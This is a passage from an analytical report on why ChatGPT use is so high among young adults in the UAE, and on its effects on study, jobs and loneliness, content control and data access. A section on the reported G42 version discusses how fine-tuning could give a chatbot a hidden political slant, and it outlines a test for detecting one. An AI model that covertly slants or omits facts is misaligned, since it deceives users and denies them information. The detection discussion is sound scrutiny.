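Most of the government deals are too recent to be a major cause. A senior official told Essaid that Abu Dhabi's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026. More than half of the UAE's young adults already used ChatGPT every week by then. Stanciuc described a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to businesses, government and schools, but it dates from 2 November 2026, the same week as Solaimani's statement. OpenAI had probably finished its count by then, in which case the agreement can't have affected it.

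University licences have the same limits. They may matter for students, but people aged 18 to 24 are only about a quarter of young adults, and not all of them study. It is also unclear how many UAE students have licences. Cheap personal plans are a weak explanation too, because OpenAI offers them in many countries and people on the free plan already count as users. A cheaper subscription is more likely to lead existing users to send more messages than to attract new users.

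### Trust in AI

About 67% of people in the UAE say they trust AI, compared with about 32% of Americans, according to the 2025 Trust Barometer, a survey by the public relations company Edelman that Microsoft cites. Greater trust could plausibly raise use, since people who expect a chatbot to give false answers or leak private information are less likely to try it.

Microsoft doesn't give the wording of the survey question. Edelman usually asks how much people trust businesses in an industry to do what is right, on a scale from one to nine, and counts the top four answers as trust. If it did so here, the survey measured confidence in AI companies, which is different from believing what ChatGPT says. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reported the result as 67% of the UAE's population trusting AI technology. That claim is too broad for an online survey, which probably reached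 few labourers.

Trust can also result from use. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year to write letters without serious problems will probably trust it more than someone who has only read about it. A single survey can't separate this effect from the effect of trust on use.

Data from other countries offer little support for the trust explanation. Microsoft says that Western European countries average the same level of trust as the United States, but its estimate of AI use is 47.8% in France, 31.1% in Germany and 31.3% in the United States. The Stanford study that Microsoft cites found very positive attitudes to AI in Thailand and Turkey, where use is only 12.4% and 17.4%. Both countries are poorer than the UAE, so trust might still matter once people have good access to AI, but it clearly isn't enough without that access.

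### Countries that share some of the same traits

The table compares the UAE with four other countries where internet access is close to universal. The last column gives Microsoft's estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

| Country | Are most residents foreign? | Richer than the UAE per person? | First national AI strategy | Working-age residents who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | – | 2017 | 70.1% |
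| Singapore | No | Yes | 2019 | 63.4% |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | 2019 | 41.8% |
| United States | No | Yes | 2019 | 31.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | 2020 | 29.4% |

Qatar is the most useful comparison. Like the UAE, it is rich, most of its residents are foreign workers, internet use is widespread, and the government has an AI strategy, yet its estimated rate of use is 28 percentage points lower. These shared traits may explain why Qatar is above the world average of 17.8%, but they can't explain the UAE's lead over Qatar unless they have a different effect in the UAE, for example because more of its migrants have office jobs.

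Singapore shows that a country can have high use without a foreign majority. Its rate was 58.6% in the first half of 2025, less than a point behind the UAE's. By the first quarter of 2026, the UAE had gained 10.7 points and Singapore had gained 4.8. Something seems to have sped up use in the UAE in that time, which included the Stargate announcement, the new school subject and the start of Abu Dhabi's work with OpenAI. But South Korea gained 11.2 points over the same period, which Microsoft credits partly to AI models' improved Korean and a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits.

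Having an AI industry at home doesn't guarantee high use. The United States leads the world in building AI models and data centres, but it ranked 21st for AI use among working-age people in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The policy explanation has the most difficulty accounting for Saudi Arabia, where the government has also promoted AI heavily and spent a great deal on it, but use is less than half the UAE's. Saudi Arabia may only be late. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) reported that it rose from 30th to 25th in the second quarter, the largest climb of any country. But an early start isn't enough either. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, months before the UAE, and its estimated rate of use is 37.3%. Canada's strategy was mostly about research, so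 the UAE's may have been better designed to get people using AI.

The best explanation for the UAE and Singapore's lead may be that both are small, international business centres where many people work in finance, trade or travel and use English with colleagues from other countries. ChatGPT is useful every day in these jobs. Ireland, which hosts the European offices of many multinational companies, comes fourth in Microsoft's ranking at 48.4%.

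This explanation doesn't cover the UAE's manual workers, most of whom would have to use ChatGPT for the 80% figure to hold. Business centres also have many office computers per resident, and Microsoft's method may count extra computers as extra AI users. Such an error could partly explain why the UAE and Singapore rank highest.

### Why official accounts favour policy

Published accounts mostly credit government policy. An article in The National says that the UAE's first place "did not happen by accident" and points to the appointment of an AI minister in 2017, the strategy and years of investment. It acknowledges that the ranking measures how many people use AI, not how sophisticated that use is. Microsoft's January report attributes the UAE's lead to deliberate policy choices. Middle East AI News does too, but it mistakenly attributes the same argument to Microsoft's report on the first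 quarter of 2026, which gives the UAE's percentage without explaining it.

Microsoft has invested in G42 and sells to governments, which like to hear that their decisions worked. It would therefore probably credit the government's decisions whether or not that explanation was true. A minister and a strategy are also easier to write about than the number of accountants who moved to Dubai.

A ranking can't show that policy caused the UAE's high use, because nobody can observe what use would have been without policies such as appointing an AI minister. Anyone who starts with the top-ranked country and looks for distinctive policies will find some. A fair test would also include countries that tried similar policies and ended up in the middle of the ranking.

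Comparing similar people would be more informative than comparing countries. If Indian accountants in Dubai use ChatGPT much more than Indian accountants in Doha, something about the UAE itself probably matters. If they use it equally, the gap between the UAE and Qatar mostly comes from the kinds of jobs each country offers. Within the UAE, a survey could compare people who arrived last year with those who have lived there since 2017. If Microsoft's familiarity argument is right, the long-term residents should use ChatGPT more, at least among people of the same age in the same kind of job.

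## What do young adults use it for, and what does it do to their study and work?

A weekly user could be a nurse who asks ChatGPT to convert one recipe into grams or a student who works with it for four hours a day, and it is unlikely to affect them in the same way. The 80% figure could therefore mean that ChatGPT has changed how young adults in the UAE study and work, or only that most of them look something up with it now and then.

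### How unevenly people use it

In January 2026, OpenAI compared how much reasoning its models did for different users. Reasoning is the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and harder requests need more of it. Among Plus subscribers, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. If the same people ranked high on both measures, they also sent more than twice as many messages as the median user.

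This measure reflects difficulty more than time. Someone who spends an evening chatting about a breakup may use less reasoning than someone who asks one hard statistics question. The measure also covers only Plus subscribers. The gap among all weekly users is probably wider, since many free users send only a few messages.

Counting only Plus subscribers also distorts comparisons between countries. Average use of reasoning was highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, but OpenAI warns that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for Plus there may be unusually keen. Still, a country can have a core of heavy users even when few people there use AI, as in Pakistan, where Microsoft put AI use at only 11.4% in early 2026.

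Even when their employers pay for ChatGPT, some people have never used its advanced features. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

People seem to use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. In its June 2026 report on adoption, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them to the end of May, so it could follow only those who joined before December for a full six months. The task count is a running total across 53 categories, so it can only go up.

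Some of the growth in messages per user may come from light users leaving. Suppose five people send one message a day and five send three, for an average of two. If the light users quit and OpenAI drops them from the average, it rises 50%, to three, even though the remaining users send no more messages than before. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept people who stopped in the average.

OpenAI's figures imply that the UAE gained about 1.4 million young weekly users in the year to November 2026, nearly four in ten of the current total. If that growth is real, many of them are probably still in their first months of using ChatGPT, so use could deepen a good deal even after the share of young adults using it stops rising.

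The best UAE evidence on how heavily people use AI is a year old and covers only use at work. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy PwC, 72% of UAE employees used AI at work but only 24% used it daily, according to Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers lead the world on AI adoption at work*. PwC's *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025* describes its UAE sample as young and highly educated, and such people probably use AI more than average.

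By comparison, 31% of Americans under 30 told Pew in February 2026 that they used a chatbot daily. The questions differ too much to rank the two countries, since Pew also counted use at home. But there is little sign that the UAE's lead in how heavily young adults use chatbots is as large as its lead seems to be in how many use them.

### What people ask for

Practical guidance, writing and looking for information are the most common uses of ChatGPT worldwide, according to OpenAI's August 2026 release. The fastest-growing use is making and analysing images and other media, which accounts for 7.8% of messages. At work, people are more than twice as likely as they are elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something, such as an edited letter or code. Outside work, they mostly ask questions.

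According to a 2025 OpenAI research paper by Chatterji and colleagues, only about 23% of messages from users under 26 concerned work, and the share rose with age until around retirement. Across all ages, roughly one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching.

These worldwide figures are a poor guide to young adults in the UAE. Young users elsewhere include many students, but only about a quarter of the UAE's young adults are aged 18 to 24, and most of the rest came to the country to work. Work probably accounts for more than 23% of their use. OpenAI has the records to check this by breaking down UAE messages by topic and age.

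The largest recent UAE survey appeared on 5 November 2026. *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers* (Abigael, 2026) reported that it covered more than 5,000 residents, that many of them turn to AI for health and investment advice, and that workers worry about AI taking their jobs. Sirajlive (2026), a Malayalam-language news site apparently covering the same study, reported that 85% of employees use AI at work and 67% fear losing their jobs because of it. It is unclear who ran the study, how they recruited people and how old the respondents were.

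The sample of 5,000 is large but probably includes too few manual workers. If they make up 55% of the national labour force, as they did in Abu Dhabi in 2024, at least 73% of them would have to use AI at work for the overall figure to reach 85%, even if every other worker did. A bricklayer might use ChatGPT at home to write to his bank, but he has much less use for it on a building site.

Other surveys of the UAE have the same weakness. KPMG (2025) reported that 97% of UAE respondents to a University of Melbourne survey used AI for work, study or personal purposes, when Microsoft's estimate for working-age residents was around 60%. Al Bayan's *75 % من موظفي الإمارات يعززون قراراتهم بفضل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported in October that 90% of employees use AI weekly. These percentages probably describe office workers reasonably well, but none measures ChatGPT use among people aged 18 to 34.

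Health and investment advice stand out because a wrong answer can do serious harm. The investment finding fits a June 2026 HSBC report, covered by Al Bayan, which found that investors in the UAE are among the most enthusiastic adopters of AI tools. But investors tend to be older and richer than most people, so this may not apply to a 24-year-old shop assistant. Health questions are probably more common. A migrant who struggles to describe a symptom to a doctor in English can describe it to ChatGPT in Tagalog. This helps if he then sees the doctor, but may harm him if he doesn't.

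### Studying with a chatbot

Studies disagree about whether AI helps students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which students did worse with a general chatbot or a centrally designed tool. It also notes that many studies of AI in education cover a single course or last only hours or weeks.

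They found a gain in their own trial, which ran for three semesters and ended in spring 2026. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would introduce AI immediately and which would wait a term. They compared how each class's results had changed since earlier years.

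Instructors designed their own tools with technical help from the researchers. Some built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview simulated clients. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Students typically took the exams on paper, under supervision and without AI.

The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) because it rests on only 44 class-terms during the experiment. The instructors were presumably more enthusiastic about AI than most instructors. They also knew whether their class had the new tools, which could have affected how they prepared students for the exam, although the researchers excluded classes whose assessments changed in any important way.

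Li and colleagues think their result was positive because instructors knew their students and could adjust the tools, whereas earlier studies imposed one tool on everyone. That is plausible, but their control classes had no new AI tool, so the trial can't show that tools adjusted by instructors work better than standard ones.

The trial also gives reason for caution about relying on what people say about AI. Among students who answered a survey, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. But course evaluations showed no detectable improvement compared with those of control classes. Use was also uneven. One instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

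*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) is probably the closest trial to the situation of a UAE student using ChatGPT with no teacher designing or supervising its use. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

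Two large observational studies summarised in Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (July 2026) fit that pattern. One followed 26,811 students and the other analysed 500,000 grades at Berkeley, and both found a gap between homework and exam scores in courses exposed to AI. The gap doesn't prove that students learned less, because it would also appear if AI raised their homework scores and left their exam scores unchanged.

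Adults who study with a clear goal may do better. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains (within a quarter of a standard deviation) on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate courses. The AI tutors planned lessons around each student's mistakes on a first test, which is more structure than most people give themselves.

Many universities in the UAE teach in English from American or British curricula, so young people there probably respond to AI tutoring much as students elsewhere do, at least in technical subjects. They probably also run the same risk of finishing homework without learning anything. The results for essays are less certain to apply, because many students in the UAE write in a second or third language. ChatGPT may help them understand a difficult text, but it can also let them skip the writing practice they need most.

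The trial by Li and colleagues estimates the effect of adding a course tool, rather than the effect of ChatGPT itself, because students in the control classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own. This is the effect a UAE university needs to know when deciding whether to introduce such a tool. The trial doesn't show whether students would learn more if ChatGPT didn't exist. That would be difficult to test in the UAE because, with nearly 80% of young adults there using it every week, it would be hard to find a normal group of students who don't.

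The UAE lacks a comparison of supervised exam results for similar students who did and didn't get an AI tool. OpenAI's education programme, in which the UAE is a partner, is supposed to include research on how AI affects learning, so it may eventually produce some results. Universities could also make the comparison themselves by giving a tool to randomly chosen classes a term before the rest.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

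The best-known evidence on early careers comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses data from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with jobs in which it can do few. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the others after ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

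An update puts the relative fall at 19% by June 2026, as *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports. That doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. Employment at these ages fell by 11% in the most exposed jobs and grew by 10% in the least exposed:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, or 19% lower

So nearly half of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. Experienced workers in the same exposed jobs saw no comparable decline. Employment among young workers fell only in jobs where employers use AI to automate tasks. In jobs where workers use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, and experienced workers gained most.

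Other research suggests that companies are cutting junior jobs more by hiring fewer beginners than by dismissing them. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American firms that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a British study with a similar result. Beginners also face more competition for the remaining jobs. In May 2026, 30% of applications for entry-level jobs on the American site Indeed came from people with at least ten years' experience.

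Some economists doubt that AI caused the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. American interest rates rose sharply that year, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, cut back after a hiring boom. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment. Chandar, who also worked on the payroll study, found no systematic difference between exposed and other jobs in the US government's household survey.

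A general hiring slowdown can also look like discrimination against the young. Suppose a company employs 100 people of each age from 22 to 25, then stops hiring for a year for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if nobody leaves, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The company now has 300 workers aged 22 to 25 instead of 400, a fall of 25%.

That example weakens the payroll finding only if hiring slowed more in exposed jobs than elsewhere, which may have happened in 2022 and 2023. It is less convincing for the most recent data, because the gap has widened with every update, more than three years after the technology boom ended, and appears only where employers use AI to automate. AI has therefore probably reduced hiring of young Americans in some occupations, though by less than 19%.

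AI's effects on young people's jobs depend on how employers use it. A young copywriter who never opens ChatGPT can still lose work to it, so even an accurate figure for how many young adults use ChatGPT couldn't be used to predict how many AI will put out of work.

### Work in a country where residence depends on a job

The American findings apply directly to only a small part of the UAE's young adults. In the UN projection, people aged 22 to 25 make up about a fifth of residents aged 18 to 34. If 44% of them do manual work, the rest are about one in nine young adults, and not all of those have jobs that AI could largely automate. The UAE's many junior accountants, programmers and customer service staff are the most likely to face what young Americans have faced.

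Losing a job could have more serious consequences for a young foreign worker in the UAE than for a young American. The American can move back in with his parents while he looks for another job. The foreign worker usually has a limited period to find one before he must leave the country, unless he has a long-term permit or a relative can sponsor him. Young Emiratis have more protection, because the government requires larger private companies to employ a minimum share of citizens in skilled jobs.

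Under the same rules, the UAE's unemployment rate could stay low even as entry-level office work shrank. If a bank in Dubai replaces ten junior analysts with software, those who can't find other work go home and no longer count as unemployed. If the bank instead decides not to recruit ten graduates from Mumbai, they never arrive, so they aren't counted either.

New work permits, by age and occupation, would be a much better measure. If AI were reducing junior hiring, permits for accountants aged 22 to 25 should fall relative to those for accountants aged 35 to 44 and those for young electricians. The authorities that issue them presumably have this data. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer UAE Analysis* is more optimistic and says that companies use AI to create value, not to cut jobs. But PwC relies on job advertisements, which can't show whom an employer let go.

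Surveys of workers' fears don't fill the gap. In the November study, 67% feared for their jobs, compared with 23% in a survey by the recruitment company Michael Page, according to Pereira's *Only 23% of UAE workers fear AI, but office risks mount*. Gulf News' *Dubai: 94% of government staff back generative AI* reports that 55% of Dubai government employees expressed some concern that AI would displace jobs, and that better educated staff worried less. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions and who answered them.

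In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, *Rise of AI creates job worries, UAE survey finds* (Webster, 2023) already reported that more than half of UAE workers worried about losing their jobs to robots or AI within ten years, and that younger people were more concerned about their careers. Many people still seem hopeful about the economy, which they can be even if they expect to lose their own jobs. In The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026), 66% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa expected AI to create more good jobs than it destroys.

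The evidence on how AI affects people who keep their jobs is mostly self-reported. In the 2025 PwC survey, 83% of UAE employees said AI had made them more productive. Al Bayan's October report mentions a gap between the time people save and the quality of what they produce. Saving time doesn't necessarily mean having less to do. In a survey by the staffing company TASC, 86% of workers reported having more responsibilities, according to TradeArabia's *86% of UAE workers report more job responsibilities despite AI* (2026).

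Young workers may also gain less than their managers. The research company SixthFactor found that belief in AI's benefits at work was strongest among senior professionals, and its founder told Aletihad (2026) that this challenges the assumption that young people drive adoption. Among residents earning at least 30,000 dirhams a month, 71.8% responded positively about AI and productivity. These findings fit the American payroll data, in which experienced workers gained most where AI served as an aid. A trainee may miss errors in a draft contract that a manager would catch. But managers may also view AI more favorably because they chose the tool themselves.

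### Loneliness and heavy use

Most people don't use ChatGPT mainly for company. In the 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues, only about 2% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. However, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that rate applied to 3.75 million young adults in the UAE, it would be about 5,600 people in a week.

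In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more emotionally and to socialise less.

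The trial can't show that heavy use caused any of this, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The conditions that the researchers did assign had small and mixed effects. For example, conversations about personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The trial also lasted only four weeks, while some people have now used ChatGPT for years.

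The link between loneliness and heavy use could matter more in the UAE than in most countries. Many young residents live far from their families, and low-paid workers usually can't bring a spouse or children because sponsoring them requires a minimum salary. A man who shares a room with five colleagues may still have nobody he wants to tell about his debts. Talking to ChatGPT might comfort him, or it might replace calls home.

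To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same young residents for at least a year, recording how much they use ChatGPT and how often they see or call other people. The study would have to include manual workers, whom online surveys tend to miss. To separate cause from effect, researchers could also pay a random selection of heavy users to cut back for a month or two.

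## Who controls what ChatGPT says in the UAE, and what happens to users' data?

OpenAI controls ChatGPT's answers in the UAE, but it has to take local law into account. It also holds ordinary users' conversations and can give them to a government under certain conditions. Users mostly have to trust that OpenAI follows its published rules on both, because there is little public evidence of how it applies them in the UAE.

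This would matter less if young people used a dozen different assistants. If about 3.75 million young adults use ChatGPT every week, a change in how it answers questions about divorce law or the Iran war could reach many of them within days. They might not notice the change because, unlike a newspaper, which prints the same page for every buyer, ChatGPT writes each answer for one person and words it differently each time.

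Still, most people ask ChatGPT for practical help, not for its view of the government, and they can also get information from television, search engines and friends. Control over personal data affects more of them, because anyone who confides in ChatGPT leaves a written record with an American company.

### The version OpenAI discussed with G42

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 6 February, reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. This version was expected to be fluent in the Emirati dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that it was for the UAE government's use.

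An unnamed person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This account doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. But G42 is close to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model because training a new one would cost too much. In fine-tuning, engineers train a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. To teach it a dialect, they could use thousands of questions in Emirati Arabic, each with a good reply. A person familiar with OpenAI's technique told Albergotti that subtle adjustments can help the model make better use of the dialect samples in its original training text.

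Engineers could use the same technique to teach a model a political line. They would only need to pair questions about the government with approving answers, and users couldn't see which examples the engineers had chosen.

Issandr Amrani, who writes about the Arab world, found the plan odd and asked in a comment on Semafor's story why the UAE wasn't relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced (Amrani, 2026). Those models are probably too far behind for some work. Albergotti wrote that only the United States and China can build the most capable models.

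The UAE is still developing its own models, though. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported in October that Abu Dhabi's AI university and a local company, Inception42, had developed Jais 3. The Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries. Its developers say it also understands cultural context, according to *«جيس 3».. ذكاء اصطناعي إماراتي يفهم اللهجات والسياق الثقافي* (Bayoumi, 2026). A government with a model like this can use it where dialect or political control matters most, or turn to it if OpenAI refuses a request.

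There is no sign that OpenAI has launched the G42 version, although officials could be using it without a public announcement. It may be connected to OpenAI's work with Abu Dhabi's government, which Essaid says also began early in 2026. But Albergotti described a chatbot for the national government, whereas the November agreement is with one emirate and is about processing times.

OpenAI has a financial reason to accommodate the UAE. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor backed by G42, bought shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. When OpenAI signed its November agreements, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

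A small shareholding doesn't entitle an investor to edit answers or read conversations. But a company that needs this much money may find it harder to refuse a request from the same government. Users who switched to Claude would still be using a product backed by MGX, which co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported.

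### What OpenAI's rules allow

The young adults in Solaimani's figure presumably use the public version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI says will remain available in the UAE. Albergotti reported that it will work much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI plans to follow the law in those cases and tell users when it does. Albergotti gave the hypothetical example of a country that banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks local law.

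*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, sets out its rules for adapting ChatGPT to different countries. In the consumer product, local adaptation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT leaves something out because of a legal requirement, the answer must state the type of information omitted and the reason, though not the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds, so an unmarked sentence praising the government would break the rules.

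OpenAI also has "red-line principles" that forbid using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. These principles apply to every use of the models, including under OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments in which the UAE was the first partner.

These rules come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 allows local adaptation to override the binding rules only where the law requires it (OpenAI, 2025). A government could therefore widen this exception by passing a law. OpenAI could still refuse to comply, but it might lose access to the country.

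The Model Spec also encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow OpenAI's extra principles for consumers, but doesn't require them to.

| Version of ChatGPT | Do the red lines apply? | Do the extra consumer principles apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts run by employers or universities | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| A version for the UAE government | Yes | Probably not required |

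The last row is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published terms for the G42 version. If the consumer principles don't apply to it, the meaning of "manipulation" becomes important. A chatbot that gives civil servants the official position on a border dispute does roughly what a press office does. The same chatbot would be much harder to defend if citizens asked about their legal rights and it hid the ones the government disliked.

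This could affect students too, since OpenAI's November agreements appear to cover education. A student might use a version with her university's instructions in class and the public version at home. OpenAI argues that people can always use the public version for a transparent experience, but they can do so only while the UAE allows access to it.

In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* described another OpenAI commitment, never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that OpenAI gives the model along with a conversation. The promise is useful, but fine-tuning could produce the same slant without a system message. For the public version, the rule against changing the balance of facts should cover that case.

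OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. ChatGPT may therefore omit something without saying so, even if nobody at OpenAI or in the government intended it.

### How to test for a political slant

Outsiders can test the public version without OpenAI's help. For example, researchers could write 100 questions about Gulf politics and ask them in English and Arabic, from internet connections in Abu Dhabi and London. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, they should ask each question perhaps 20 times for each combination of language and city, which would produce 8,000 answers.

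If answers in the same language differed between the two cities, that would suggest a restriction based on location. A difference between English and Arabic would be harder to interpret. Models are trained partly on news articles, and much of the Arabic press in the Gulf has close ties to governments, so ChatGPT's answers could be more favorable to the UAE's rulers in Arabic than in English even if OpenAI had changed nothing for the UAE.

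The researchers would also need to look for facts that ChatGPT omits without notice. These omissions are harder to count than refusals, because the researchers would have to decide in advance what a good answer should contain, such as the charges, the verdict and the main criticisms of a political trial. The government version would be much harder to test, because outsiders presumably couldn't use it.

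### Is local adaptation a good idea?

Adapting a chatbot to a country can make it more useful to people there. A tenant in Sharjah who asks about a rent increase needs to know Sharjah's rules. OpenAI is testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. A government chatbot that understands spoken Emirati Arabic could help older citizens who find official forms difficult.

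Most of the young adults counted in the 80% figure are foreign, though, and many of them would gain more if ChatGPT worked better in Hindi, Urdu or Tagalog.

Restricting answers to comply with the law can also be defensible. If OpenAI refused, the UAE could block ChatGPT, and residents would lose the whole service rather than a few answers. Users who see a notice that something is missing at least know to look elsewhere.

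But UAE law broadly restricts political speech, so complying with it could remove information that people need to judge their government. Some users who see a legal warning may also stop asking even legal questions about the subject.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media. Users can sometimes get around a model's restrictions, and they can run freely available models on their own devices. These options will help people determined to find something out, but someone who mainly uses ChatGPT to improve a CV is unlikely to install another model to check what ChatGPT says about UAE politics.

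A few clearly marked legal restrictions are probably better for residents than losing ChatGPT. A hidden political line is much harder to justify, because a chatbot can speak Emirati Arabic and explain UAE rental laws without one.

### UAE law on speech and data

The UAE's main law on online speech is its 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, Federal Decree-Law No. 34. It criminalises spreading false news online, or information that contradicts official announcements. The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000), and both double if the offence happens during a crisis or stirs up public opinion against the authorities. The law also punishes publishing material that harms the state's reputation.

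These offences mostly involve spreading information, so asking ChatGPT a question in private is safer than posting the answer. A resident who asks about a missile strike, gets a wrong answer and forwards it to a WhatsApp group could be in legal trouble even though the mistake came from ChatGPT. It is less certain whether OpenAI legally "publishes" an answer by showing it to one person.

A VPN doesn't remove the risk. The same law sets heavy fines for disguising an IP address to commit a crime or prevent its discovery.

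A separate 2021 law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45, protects personal data. It generally requires consent or another legal ground for using someone's data, and gives people the right to see, correct and erase it. It applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in the UAE, so it should cover OpenAI. But it exempts government bodies that hold personal data, and data held by the security and judicial authorities. Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's financial free zones have their own data laws.

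The government still hadn't issued the law's detailed regulations in 2025, which made it harder to know how strictly the law would apply. Even if fully enforced, it would protect residents from companies much more than from the state.

### Data residency doesn't cover personal accounts

Since November 2025, OpenAI has let organisations store ChatGPT data in the UAE, but the option doesn't cover personal plans. It is for eligible business and education customers and for developers who build on OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

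Data residency determines where OpenAI stores content, including conversations, uploaded files and backups. Inference residency determines where its chips process that content to produce an answer. OpenAI introduced inference residency in the UAE in August 2026 and offers it in only two other regions, the United States and Europe.

Neither option keeps all data in the country. Account names, billing details and login records may go elsewhere, and some processing, such as extracting text from a PDF, may happen elsewhere too. If ChatGPT searches the web or uses another company's app, the outside company's terms apply to the data sent to it.

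Customers also give up some features to have their data processed in the UAE. By October 2026 they could use only two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and couldn't generate images. At launch, the only model was GPT-5.2, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*.

In 2025, OpenAI named Khalifa University and NYU Abu Dhabi among its customers. If a student's university chose UAE storage, OpenAI would keep the conversations from her university account in the country, but it makes no such promise about her personal account.

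Storing data locally doesn't necessarily make it more private. It can help a bank comply with its regulator and may reduce the number of foreign companies that handle the data, but it also puts the servers within reach of UAE courts and police. OpenAI encrypts stored data, so seizing a server wouldn't necessarily reveal conversations, but a court could still order OpenAI or its customer to hand them over.

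### How authorities can ask for conversations

A government that wants a UAE resident's personal conversations would usually have to ask OpenAI's American company, which serves most users outside Europe. OpenAI's policy on such requests, in force since January 2026, gives foreign authorities two main routes (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may answer a foreign legal order directly if the order would be binding on a company in that country and complying is consistent with US law and international human rights standards. Otherwise, the foreign government has to go through the American authorities, for example under a legal assistance treaty.

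The first route leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. An order to identify a kidnapper would probably pass its human rights test, and one to identify someone who criticised the president should fail. Cases in between would be harder to judge, such as an order to identify someone accused of spreading a rumour that caused panic. In an emergency, OpenAI may also disclose data without a legal order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

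OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances. If a legal ban on telling them expires, OpenAI then notifies them.

The policy is less firm about requests to restrict content. OpenAI considers each request's legal basis and effect on human rights, and "reserves the right" to tell users about it unless the law forbids this. But in its localisation rules, OpenAI promises a notice in every affected answer. If a UAE order banned both a topic and any mention of the ban, OpenAI would have to break that promise or defy the order.

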